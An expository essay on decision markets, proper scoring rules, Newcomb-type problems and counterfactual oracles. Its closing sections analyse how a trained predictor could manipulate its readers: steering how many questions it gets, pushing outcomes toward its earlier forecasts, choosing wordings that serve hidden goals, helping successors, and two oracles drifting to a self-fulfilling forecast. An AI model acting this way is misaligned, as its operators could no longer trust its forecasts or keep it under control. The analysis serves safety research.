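Paying for improvements doesn't remove the problem. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, the solar market is void and he earns nothing. If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which he considers the worse investment, and he expects to earn 2/9 under the paper's quadratic score.

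Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this difficulty is general. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules*, they showed that if a decision maker always takes the action whose forecast she likes best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that she takes the best action and gets an honest forecast about it. Under the quadratic score, for example, an honest forecast has the same expected loss, 0.09, whether the action succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. The predictor therefore does better when she takes an action with a more predictable outcome, even if another action is more likely to succeed.

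A rule that treats success and failure differently can do better. Armstrong adds F² to the quadratic score, which gives the predictor a higher expected score when success is more likely. The predictor then scores best if she takes A, and it maximises its score by reporting 0.6. Chen and colleagues extend this idea to asking one expert for a recommendation. In the simplest case, the company pays the expert a share of its profit and follows his advice. Chen and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist exactly when a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences over the probabilities of outcomes. Anyone who maximises an expected value meets this condition.

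This gives the decision maker the right action but no reliable forecast about B, because the predictor can report any number below 0.6 for B without penalty. It also works for only one expert, and Chen and colleagues don't settle how to reward several. Hudson adds that the decision maker has to specify how much she values each outcome, which is often difficult.

### Giving every action a chance

To get honest forecasts about all the actions, the decision maker has to give each one some chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues prove this for markets by comparing two traders who disagree only about an action that has no chance of being taken. Any given report earns both traders the same expected payment, so no scoring rule can make the honest report the single best one for each of them. The theorem has exceptions when there is only one predictor, but Chen and colleagues doubt that these are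 useful in practice.

The remedy dates from 2011, when Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proposed choosing the action at random and dividing the score by its probability. Let φ_a be the probability that the decision maker takes action a once she has seen the forecasts. Let o_a be the forecast about a and F_a the outcome if she takes it. If she does take a, the predictor receives S(F_a, o_a) / φ_a, where S is a strictly proper scoring rule. Its expected score is

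Σ φ_a × 𝔼[S(F_a, o_a)] / φ_a = Σ 𝔼[S(F_a, o_a)],

where both sums run over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by making one action look better than another. Its expected score is what it would earn if she could test every action, and it does best by being honest about each.

In the example, suppose she takes the better-looking action with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.05. An honest predictor has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If the predictor instead reports A as 0.05, B still looks better, but the expected loss on A rises by 0.55², bringing the total to about 0.63.

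Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the rest. But if the assistant might mark any question, and divides the score by the chance of choosing that question, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

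The counterfactual oracle does not need the division because its answer does not affect the probability of erasure. In a decision market, the forecasts determine which action is likely, so a score without the division would give the predictor a reason to influence the choice.

### What the random choice costs

If the decision maker takes the worse action, B, with probability 0.05, she succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575, 0.025 less than if she always took A. The payments for B are also multiplied by 20. A predictor that gave B no chance of success could therefore lose 20 instead of 1 if she took B and it succeeded.

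Reducing the chance to 1% would cut the loss in success probability to 0.005 but multiply the payments for B by 100. Chen and colleagues show that her maximum possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. They therefore propose that she give every action the smallest chance for which she could still afford the payments, and add the remaining probability to the action she prefers. If she could owe at most 1,000 on any action before the division, and her budget is 20,000, each action needs a chance of at least 5%. Her preferred action then gets 95% if there are two actions, but only 55% if there are ten.

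The argument also assumes that predictors care only about their expected payment, not about how much the actual payment could vary. It applies to each forecast separately, so a trader who makes several forecasts may still gain by misleading other traders first and correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, keep the random choice but change who bears the risk. Traders buy securities that pay 1/φ_a if the decision maker takes action a and the specified outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. If B has a 5% chance of being chosen, a security on its success pays 20. A trader who thinks that B would succeed with probability 0.2 values this security at 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2, so he will buy it for 0.1. He expects to lose his 0.1 in 99 cases out of 100, but he cannot lose more than that.

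The expected payoffs are the same as with scores, and buying securities is familiar to people who have traded in other markets. But the market's operator may owe 20 for each security sold at 0.1, and cannot know in advance how many will be sold. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on part of this liability.

### What the predictors have to believe

Because φ_a cancels out, predictors don't need to know it. A predictor that is unsure whether B has a 5% or a 30% chance of being chosen expects the same score either way. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker doesn't have to set the probabilities beforehand. She can read the final forecasts, choose any probabilities above zero, make the draw and then divide the score by the probability she used. Predictors only have to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen and that she will score them this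 way.

That trust may be hard to earn. Suppose she announces a 5% chance of taking the less promising action and pays on that basis, but sometimes takes the favourite even when the draw selects the other action. In the example, the predictor still does best by forecasting honestly if she obeys at least about half of those draws. If she obeys only 45% of them, the predictor does better to forecast about 0.25 for both actions, with B slightly ahead, which gives an expected loss of 0.279 compared with 0.287 for honest forecasts.

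Chen and colleagues (2011) consider a project manager who uses a decision market to choose between two software developers. She must be willing to hire the slower one occasionally, which they concede is "simply not credible behavior". The commitment devices that can hold people to a promised trial may help here too, because everyone can see whom she hired. However, Hudson notes that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. If the predictor is a machine that learns from tested forecasts, it also needs a great deal of data when the chance of a test is small.

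*Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research agenda for group decision-making, still describes using markets to make real-world decisions as a hard problem, citing Othman and Sandholm's result and the need to randomise.

### Doing without random bad actions

One alternative relies on the predictors' uncertainty about each other. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), all predictors report at the same time, and none of them sees the reports that will affect their own score. Each predictor therefore thinks every option has some chance of being chosen, even though a fixed rule turns the reports into a decision. The result requires the predictors to share the same prior beliefs, along with further technical conditions. It doesn't work for a single predictor, which can work out the decision from its own report.

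Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, instead score predictors against a proxy for the outcome. Suppose a company must choose between two product lines, and its director has a noisy signal about one of them, such as a small customer survey. The predictors, who have signals of their own, forecast for each product whether her signal would be favourable. She then scores the forecast about the product her signal concerns. Her decision does not affect these scores, so she can always choose the product that looks best.

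In their simulations, a signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. A predictor that gives a product a success probability of r should therefore forecast a favourable signal with probability

s = (1 + r) / 3.

For products that succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, s is about 0.53 and 0.37. The director can recover r as 3s − 1 and then take her own signal into account. In the simulations, she and the predictors learned to use the signals by trial and error. The results suggest that they can perform about as well as a calculation that uses all the predictors' information.

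The method depends on her signal being equally reliable and independent of the predictors' signals, apart from their shared connection with the outcome. The predictors must not be able to see her signal, and she must know how it relates to success or learn this from past decisions. If her survey would not detect a fault in the product, a predictor that knows about the fault should still forecast a favourable survey, because she pays for predicting the survey.

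If the decision maker has no signal of her own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that she hire one of the predictors as an adviser and pay him a share of the profit to reveal his. She could also ask two predictors for their signals and reward them for agreeing, while using earlier tasks to penalise pairs that agree without paying attention to their signals. Both versions fail if the people revealing their signals collude with the predictors trying to forecast those signals.

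### Making predictors compete

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson still scores predictions against the real outcome but uses at least two predictors. In his example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of dying is over 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it.

Suppose first that one predictor gives a single forecast for each of these patients. Under the quadratic score, its best forecast is 70%. At that forecast, the patient gets no extra care, and the expected loss is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13. Any higher forecast would bring extra care and an expected loss of at least 0.5² + 0.16 = 0.41.

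Asking for one forecast with extra care and another without it doesn't help with only one predictor. If the predictor is honest, the unit provides the care and the predictor's expected loss is 0.16. If it says that 90% would die without extra care and 95% with it, the unit withholds the care and the expected loss is 0.09.

Suppose two predictors each make both forecasts, and each is paid its own score minus the other's. For each action, the unit considers only the more favourable of the two predictors' forecasts. If both predictors give the false figures of 90% and 95%, each expects a payment of zero. But if either changed its second figure to 20%, the unit would provide extra care, and that predictor would expect to gain 0.75² = 0.5625 while the other would expect to lose the same amount.

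More generally, neither predictor can benefit from steering the unit towards a more predictable outcome, because its rival gains just as much from the easier forecast. Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no predictor could do better by changing only its own report. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind give that result.

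The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson regards this as less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same model, but leaves the case of different information to future work. The actions also have to be described in enough detail. If a diner asks only about restaurants, for example, a predictor might steer her towards an easily predicted dish. Predictors also get no extra reward for being honest about actions not taken. Both could falsely say that 60% of the patients would die without extra care, and neither would be penalised, because the unit provides the care anyway.

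A decision maker who also wants honest forecasts about other actions can choose partly at random. With competing predictors, she needs to randomize only among actions that she would be willing to risk if she knew the truth, so she doesn't have to give a catastrophic action any chance.

Hudson tested joint scoring with small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. During training, each network could take into account how its forecasts would affect the choice of action. Networks trained on their own score learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate over all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, forecasts became more accurate on both measures and the decision maker's results continued to improve. Joint scoring also reduced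 manipulation that a network had already learned. When the competing forecasts differed slightly, it reduced manipulation faster and by more than training in which forecasts had no influence on the choice.

These experiments provide only limited support for always taking the action with the best forecast, because the simulated decision maker chose at random, with a higher probability of choosing actions with better forecasts. In one variation she considered only actions with above-average prospects, and the results were much the same.

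### Forecasts that people still read

Erasure and the randomised decision market both use a random draw to create a case that people would normally avoid, so that a forecast about it can be scored. But erasure withholds the forecast, while in a decision market everyone can read the forecasts and the decision maker sometimes acts against them.

A forecast in a decision market can therefore still change what it predicts. Suppose the company's owner is considering a new business plan that would earn the company 6 if nobody read a forecast. If investors and customers react to published forecasts as before, traders will expect that reaction, and the market for this plan should settle near 10.5. Dividing the payments by the plan's chance of being chosen does not change this figure.

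She can only learn that the plan would earn 6 without a forecast by erasing the answer and then carrying out the plan. She can compare several plans if she picks one at random after each erasure and scores the forecast about it. She doesn't have to divide the score by the plan's probability, since an unread answer cannot influence her choice. But she still has to give every plan some chance of being picked, for the same reason as in a decision market.

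The draw may select a bad plan under either arrangement. After an erasure, she doesn't know the forecast for that plan. In a decision market, the draw may select B after she has read that it succeeds only one time in ten.

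## Newcomb's problem when the prediction may be discarded

The person in Newcomb's problem is never told what was predicted, but she can plan around the prediction and the chance that it will go unused. How she should plan depends on whether she can tell when it has gone unused. The two variants below are illustrations that do not come from the decision theory literature, although several well-known problems have a similar structure.

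### An agent who cannot tell

As usual, the open box holds $1,000, and the predictor is right with probability r. After the predictor makes its forecast, a random device discards it with probability u. If the forecast is discarded, a fair coin decides whether the closed box gets $1 million. Otherwise, the box gets the million only if the predictor expects the player to take that box alone. The player is not told whether the forecast was discarded or how the coin landed.

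If she takes only the closed box, evidential reasoning gives it a probability of (1 − u)r + u/2 of being full. If she takes both, the probability is (1 − u)(1 − r) + u/2. The coin contributes u/2 either way, so the difference is (1 − u)(2r − 1), and taking one box is better on average if

(1 − u)(2r − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

which means that (1 − u)(2r − 1) must exceed 0.001. When r is 0.99, this holds for any u up to about 0.999. If the device discards half of all forecasts, for example, one box is worth $745,000 on average and two boxes are worth $256,000.

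She treats this as the ordinary Newcomb's problem with a less accurate predictor. If the device discards nine in ten forecasts, a predictor that is right 99% of the time is only as useful for judging what is in the box as one that is right 54.9% of the time. Updateless reasoning leads to the same condition, because a policy of taking one box raises the chance of a full box by the same amount.

Causal reasoning recommends taking both boxes at every u, for the same reason as in the original problem, so the theories agree only when the forecast has little effect.

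Suppose she gets a hint that the device has discarded the forecast, and the predictor has allowed for her reaction to such hints. Her evidential calculation is the same, except that u is now her probability of a discard after the hint. She will still take one box unless she is about 99.9% sure that the forecast has gone unused. The threshold is this high because the prizes are so unequal. If the open box held $100,000, she would take both once she was about 90% sure.

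### An agent who knows

Now suppose that someone always tells her whether the device has discarded the forecast, and that the predictor forecasts what she would do if told that it had. When the device keeps the forecast, the closed box gets the million only if the predictor expects that she would leave the $1,000 behind if told of a discard.

When the prediction is discarded, a coin flip determines what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes is worth $501,000 on average, compared with $500,000 for taking only the opaque one. Causal and evidential agents both update on the discard and take the extra $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 gains nothing after a discard, but an agent with a policy of leaving it will usually find the million when the prediction is used.

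Let u be 0.01 and r be 0.99. An agent who leaves the $1,000 after a discard, and otherwise takes both boxes, gets an average of

0.01 × 500,000 + 0.99 × (990,000 + 1,000) = $986,090.

An agent who always takes both boxes gets $15,900. An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 after a discard. Other agents can do equally well if they commit to this before the prediction, for example by signing a contract to pay $2,000 if they take both boxes after a discard.

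When the forecast is used, the updateless agent takes both boxes, because the predictor never considered what she would do in that case. Someone who watched her only after discards would think that she always took one box, and would be wrong every time the forecast was used. An agent who always takes both boxes is easier to predict because, although she also knows which case she is in, she acts the same way in both. Behaviour when a forecast is discarded is therefore only a guide to behaviour when it is used if the agent can't tell the two cases apart or doesn't act on the difference.

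This matters for the counterfactual oracle because its readers will notice an erasure when no forecast arrives. Suppose the company's manager can raise profit from 6 to 7 in an erased year by postponing repairs, at an eventual cost of 5. A predictor that learns from erasures will then answer 7, and each published forecast of 7 will lead to a profit of 8.4 instead of 7.8. With one erasure in 100 forecasts, the manager pays 5 and gains 0.6 × 99 = 59.4. The forecast of 7 is accurate for erased years, but it is no longer what the company would earn if nobody were trying to influence the predictor.

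### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a simpler version of the same conflict. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. It tells you that the coin landed tails and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

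0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only loses $100. Nesov notes that if you had known about the deal in advance, you could have arranged to lose $1,000 to a third party unless you paid. He rules this out by having you hear about the game only after the toss. He also stipulates that you will never meet Omega again, so you can't pay in order to build a reputation.

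According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. The promise to run an expensive study after an erasure puts people in the same position, except that they know about the deal in advance and can prepare for it.

One reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. A company sells 100 lottery tickets for $100 each, with a single prize of $10,000. When only two tickets are left and you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and many people would feel that they owed him the $100. But another reader objected that you expect to go on living near Bob and that paying him maintains the relationship, and Nesov's case excludes all reasons of this kind.

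In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay in both cases always gains $9,900, and someone who would refuse in both gains nothing. An evidential reasoner now pays, because paying after tails is good evidence that you would have paid after heads. A causal reasoner still keeps the $100, because paying now cannot change what you would have done after heads.

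### Transparent boxes

In Nesov's problem, people pay after learning that they have missed the prize. People can also make their choice with the prize in front of them. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) traces this idea to *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978). In that paper's variant of Newcomb's problem, the subject takes the contents of the closed box, sees what they are, and only then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well.

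Gary Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) makes both boxes transparent and has the predictor simulate what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the larger box. The predictor puts the million there if you take only that box in the simulation, and leaves the box empty if you take both.

The exact rule matters because a transparent box reveals the prediction. Drescher points out that in the ordinary problem, the closed box hides the simulation's result from you, so the predictor can predict your choice without having to predict its own output. With transparent boxes, the predictor avoids the same difficulty by predicting what you would do if you saw the full box, regardless of what it then shows you.

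With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, people who would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million get $990,010 on average, assuming they take both boxes if they see no million. People who would always take both get $11,000. But once you can see the million, taking both boxes certainly gives you $1,000 more. An evidential agent then gets no further evidence about the box's contents from her choice, so she takes both boxes, just as a causal agent does. Greene concludes that both kinds of agent tend to end up poor in this problem.

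Drescher argues that you should still take only the million. He says that if you were going to take both, the million would not be there, even though you can see it and nothing you do will make it vanish. He calls this conclusion "shockingly counter-intuitive" and does not claim to have established it in the talk.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same choice can arise without boxes or superhuman predictors. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until he gets there. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him, and once home he would be better off keeping the money. He therefore can't sincerely promise to pay. The stranger can tell, so Parfit stays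 in the desert.

*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, compares the traveller's situation to the transparent boxes. If he values his life at $1,000,000 and the fare is $1,000, safety is like the full box and the fare like the open one. An agent who follows causal decision theory is left behind because he knows that, once in the city, he will reason that nothing he does there can put him back in the desert.

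Travellers who would pay do better than those who wouldn't, even if the driver has only an ordinary ability to read faces. Suppose she judges travellers correctly 51% of the time. A traveller who would pay gets a ride with probability 0.51, which is worth 0.51 × $999,000 = $509,490 to him. One who wouldn't pay gets a ride with probability 0.49, which is worth 0.49 × $1,000,000 = $490,000.

Most people find the case for paying stronger here than in counterfactual mugging, perhaps because the traveller has already received what he is paying for. This makes no difference under either causal or evidential reasoning, because he cannot lose the ride by refusing.

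### The causal reply

Greene quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce in which a rich psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted you would accept. Causal theorists can accept all these averages and still recommend taking the $1,000, because accepting makes you $1,000 richer than refusing would, even if he tells you about the deposit before you decide. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people who would take one box in the transparent version "insane".

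According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, causal decision theorists say that one-boxers end up rich because the predictor has chosen to reward irrational dispositions. It doesn't follow that an irrational act is worth performing once the box has been filled or left empty.

Causal theorists can also explain why people should bind themselves. If you could sign a contract on Thursday that would cost you $2,000 for accepting the psychologist's offer, you should sign, because he will take it into account on Friday and make the deposit. If you have signed nothing by Monday, you should accept the offer. On this view, it can be rational to bind yourself beforehand to do something that would otherwise be irrational. This is consistent because the contract causes the deposit, while refusing the offer on Monday does not.

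On Saturday, however, a causal agent has no reason to sign, because the psychologist has already made his prediction. She would not sign even if the contract were free, though she may know that people who sign on Saturday are nearly always rich. She also cannot prepare for deals like Nesov's, which come as a surprise. An updateless agent needs no contract in any of these cases.

Some two-boxers compare Newcomb's problem to an exam that gives points only for wrong answers, where earning points does not show that an answer is right. Drescher replies that the person in Newcomb's problem knows about the rigging before she chooses and can take it into account. A candidate who knew how the examiner would mark the paper, and wanted the points, would write wrong answers. Causal theorists can agree about the candidate, because her answers cause her mark, but they deny that taking one box causes anything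 comparable.

Greene suggests that one-boxers and two-boxers are imagining different experiments. If we vary the act and hold everything else fixed, including the prediction, taking both boxes always leaves people $1,000 richer than taking one. If we vary the decision theory that people follow, the prediction changes with it, and those whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million. Both results are causal, because the theory a person follows affects what the predictor does. One-boxers could therefore accept causal reasoning but apply it to theories instead of acts.

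The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Greene quotes, proposed a standard of this kind in 1986, under which a disposition to choose a certain way is rational if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. The standard explains the appeal of paying Omega, but a causal theorist can answer that the person facing Omega is no longer choosing a disposition, only whether to hand over $100.

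Ranking decision theories by their results is also difficult because the results depend on which predictors exist. A reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. No policy does best against every conceivable predictor, so anyone who claims that one decision theory makes people richer has to specify which predictors those people will meet. Defenders of paying can reasonably reply that Nesov's problem contains only Omega.

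### Agents who defy the forecast

People who can see what is in the boxes can base their choice on it. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes four policies. A "conformist" takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, while a "rebel" does the opposite. The table shows whether a predictor could make the contents of the box match the choice that followed, so that a full box led to taking one and an empty box to taking both. It also shows what each person would get from an infallible predictor that followed Drescher's rule.

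| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Contents that match the choice | Payoff under Drescher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Takes one | Takes one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | Takes both | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Conformist | Takes one | Takes both | Full or empty | $1,000,000 |
| Rebel | Takes both | Takes one | Neither | $0 |

The conformist's reaction function allows two self-consistent forecasts, and the rebel's allows none. Drescher's predictor can handle the rebel only because it doesn't try to match its display to her actual choice. It correctly forecasts that she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so it leaves the larger box empty. She then takes only that empty box.

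Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls a machine that behaves like the rebel a counterpredictive device. Her example is a box with a red and a green light. If somebody feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. Anyone could build one, and it would work in a deterministic world. The puzzle is that an ideal predictor that knows the past and the laws of nature should be able to calculate what the box will do, yet the box will falsify any prediction it is given.

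The announcement helps cause the flash, so the predictor has to know what it will announce before it can calculate the flash. But each time it takes its announcement into account, it has a reason to change the announcement. Ismael points out that more data or a faster computer would not help, because the box always acts after receiving the prediction.

She also denies that determinism guarantees such a predictor. The past determines the future only if it includes everything there is, and an observer inside the world can never rule out a further, undetected influence. Newcomb's problem doesn't need that guarantee, since a predictor only needs to be somewhat better than chance.

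An observer who doesn't tell the box their prediction can still predict it correctly. For example, if they see another person feed it the prediction "green", they can forecast a red flash. Announcing a probability may also help, unless the box switches abruptly at some threshold, like the officials in the epidemic example. If the box flashes green with probability 1 − p when it is given p as the probability of green, a forecast of one half is correct.

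A counterfactual oracle has an easier question to answer about such a box, because after an erasure the box receives no prediction to contradict. Suppose the box flashes green when it receives nothing. The oracle's best answer is "green", which is correct whenever the answer stays unread. If somebody feeds that answer to the box, it flashes red. The forecast is then wrong, as the company's forecast of 6 is when people read it, but here no announced answer of "green" or "red" could have been right.

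Keeping a forecast secret works only if the device can't find it out another way. In the philosopher Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the device has the same information as the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor's calculation and do the opposite of the result without being told the forecast. As Ismael notes, the outcome then depends on which of them can calculate faster. A forecast destroyed unread is vulnerable in the same way if the person it concerns can run a copy of the predictor.

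Most people are less determined than these machines. Ismael observes that predictions barely affect tides but are very disruptive in social life, where anyone in a disagreeable mood can refuse to do what others have publicly predicted she would do.

### Agents who randomise

An agent who doesn't know the forecast can still make it unreliable by letting a coin decide for her. Nozick anticipated this in a note to his original paper. If the being predicts that the agent will consciously randomise her choice, for example by tossing a coin or basing it on whether the next object she sees is blue, it leaves the closed box empty.

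Without some such stipulation, you could exploit the predictor by randomising your choice. Suppose the predictor knows how likely you are to take one box, but cannot foresee the result of your randomising device, and fills the closed box whenever you are more likely to take one box than two. If you take one box with probability 0.51, the closed box will always be full, and you will get $1,000,490 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if you always take one box.

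*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that this requires real randomness, since a predictor could simulate a pseudo-random process along with the rest of the agent. It adds that the predictor would need a separate rule for people who take one box most but not all of the time. Nozick's rule is one possibility, but it is severe, because a person who tosses a coin gets at most $1,000 even if the coin tells her to take one box.

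A milder rule is to fill the box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box. If she takes one box with probability x, she gets

x × 1,000,000 + (1 − x) × 1,000

on average. Each percentage point of two-boxing then gains her $10 and costs her $10,000, so she does best by reliably taking one box. The predictor doesn't have to guess the result of her coin toss, and she has no reason to toss one.

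### Choices that nobody makes

Even a predictor that has never been wrong has been tested only on choices that people made. It is less clear whether its forecasts also provide any information about the choices they didn't make.

In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, Schwarz describes a time traveller who offers you a game in which you may toss a fair coin, winning $2 for heads and losing $1 for tails. The time traveller adds that every fair coin tossed today will land tails, which he knows because he has seen the results. If you toss, you can expect to lose $1 and wish you hadn't tossed. If you don't toss, his report doesn't settle how your coin would have landed, because it covers only tosses that actually happen. An ordinary fair toss is worth 50 cents on average, so if yours would have been one, refusing seems to have been a mistake.

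A similar question divides people over Newcomb's problem. Suppose you take only the closed box and find $1,000,000. If the predictor's reliability extends to choices you didn't make, it would have foreseen it if you had taken both boxes, and you would have had $1,000. If its reliability covers only actual choices, you would have had $1,001,000, and the predictor would have been wrong for the first time. A record of a thousand correct forecasts is compatible with both answers. Causal theorists give the second because they hold the contents of the box fixed.

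Drescher defends the wider reading with an example about determinism. Let P be true of the universe at a given moment if the laws of nature imply that his right hand will be up exactly a billion years later. P was true a billion years ago if he raises his hand now and false if he keeps it down. He argues that he has as much choice about P as about his hand, even though he can't cause or change anything about the past. In a deterministic world, a different choice would have required either a different past or different laws. But this doesn't settle which parts of the past we should suppose to be different, and the causal theorist can allow P to vary while keeping the money where it is.

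The issue matters in practice when somebody announces a forecast. "The taxi will arrive in one minute" is useful because the taxi will come whether or not you fetch your coat. "You will catch the taxi" is much less useful if you are still deciding whether to leave. It may be correct only because you are going to hurry, so it doesn't tell you whether you could dawdle and still catch the taxi. If you would take the forecast as permission to dawdle, a predictor that is reliable about what you actually do will either foresee that reaction or avoid making the announcement.

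Ismael gives a reason not to treat such a forecast as a limit on what you can choose. She regards a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction, which you can base on what you want instead of on the evidence. Other people may find your decision difficult to predict, but asking yourself "What will I decide?" is like asking a machine which answer it is about to display, because whatever you decide will be correct.

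By choosing at random, a decision maker can learn about medical treatments she would normally reject. Someone might try to settle Newcomb's problem the same way, by tossing a coin to choose the boxes after the predictor makes its forecast. If the predictor ignores Nozick's rule and fills the box half the time, taking both boxes earns $501,000 on average and taking one earns $500,000. The causal theorist will see this as confirmation, since the coin isolates the effect of the act. But it does so by breaking the connection between the forecast and the choice, and the one-boxer's argument was about people who choose for themselves.

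## What has to be true of the predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem needs no motives, because the story simply stipulates how accurate it is. A counterfactual oracle is accurate only because it wants a high score, so the argument that it will answer 6 depends on what it wants and how it reasons. The argument makes four assumptions:

- The predictor cares only about its score on the present question.
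- It has no other goal that could decide between answers when people read them and the score is zero.
- It does not coordinate with other predictors or with later copies of itself.
- Nobody outside the arrangement can reward it.

In a thought experiment, all four can be stipulated. For a trained machine, each is a claim about what the training produced.

### Later questions

A forum reader asked why the predictor wouldn't answer every question with the message that would get it released, since Alice would eventually read one. The reply was that the predictor's episode ends before she reads anything, so a predictor that cares only about that episode gains nothing by doing this.

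A predictor that adds up its scores over many questions can gain by changing how many questions it gets. Under the quadratic score, with an erasure probability of 0.01, even its best answer to each question about the company has an expected loss of 0.01. Answering 16 instead of 6 raises the expected loss by 0.01 × 10² = 1. If publishing one such absurd forecast would make the owner stop using the predictor, giving that forecast improves its total expected score when the expected number of further questions is more than about 100. Adding F² to the score makes the expected scores positive, so the predictor's total then rises with each further question, and rises most with questions about very profitable companies.

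Rubi and Johannes, who examined how trained predictors might behave in use, describe the same two tendencies. A predictor that minimises its total inaccuracy tends to avoid questions, while one that maximises its total accuracy tends to seek a rapid stream of easy ones. Erasure doesn't remove either tendency, because the published answers are the ones that influence later questions.

Switching the predictor off after each question doesn't make it indifferent either, because a system that aims to help its successors score well can try to do so through the answer it leaves behind.

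Even a predictor that cares about only one score may try to improve that score after giving its answer. An erased answer isn't scored for a year. If the owner asks about next year's rent during that time and reads the reply, the predictor could use the reply to push the profit towards its earlier forecast. Rubi and Johannes point out that ordinary training data contain no such opportunities, so operators can't tell from good training results whether a predictor would take one. They should therefore ask it nothing else until they have scored the erased answer.

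### Goals other than the score

Suppose the predictor also likes the company to do well, and values a unit of profit w times as much as a unit of score. An erased answer cannot affect the profit, but publishing the answer o adds 0.6o to it. If q is the probability of erasure, the predictor maximises

−q × (o − 6)² + (1 − q) × 0.6wo,

leaving out terms that do not depend on o. Its best answer is

o = 6 + 0.3w × (1 − q) / q.

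With q at 0.01, a predictor that values profit a hundredth as much as score answers 6.30, and one that values it a tenth as much answers 8.97. If the operators reduce q to 0.001, even a weight of a hundredth raises the answer to about 9. Accuracy matters to the predictor only after an erasure, but its interest in the company matters in all other cases, so the rarer erasures are, the more that interest affects the answer.

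Dividing the score by q, as in a randomised decision market, largely corrects this. The best answer becomes 6 + 0.3w × (1 − q), which is 6.03 when w is 0.1. A predictor with no other goals gives the same answer with or without the division, so the operators lose little by including it if they can afford the larger payments.

A goal that only breaks ties cannot change the profit forecast, because 6 scores strictly better than any other number. But it could affect a written answer, since many wordings may be equally accurate and the predictor could choose the one that leads readers to act in ways that further the goal. Rubi and Johannes consider a predictor that uses its influence on later predictions as a tiebreaker. They would regard such a predictor as dangerous but think it unlikely, because they see no clear way for training to produce one.

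### A second predictor

Now suppose the owner's bank has a counterfactual oracle too. Both oracles predict the company's profit, and each has its own random device that erases its forecast with probability 0.01. If one forecast is missing, investors and customers use the other.

Let b be the forecast from the bank's predictor, and let E₁ be the erasure of the owner's forecast. Then

𝔼(F | E₁) = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6b) = 4.218 + 0.594b.

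If the bank's predictor answered 6, the owner's would do best to answer 7.78. The best reply to 7.78 is 8.84, and the best reply to that is 9.47. The two forecasts settle where each is the best reply to the other:

o = 4.218 / 0.406 ≈ 10.39.

This is almost the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, and it arises even though both predictors work as designed. Each leaves out the effect of its own forecast but correctly predicts that people will read the other one. In the twin network that Everitt and colleagues draw, the copy of the world where one forecast goes unread would still contain the other forecast and its readers.

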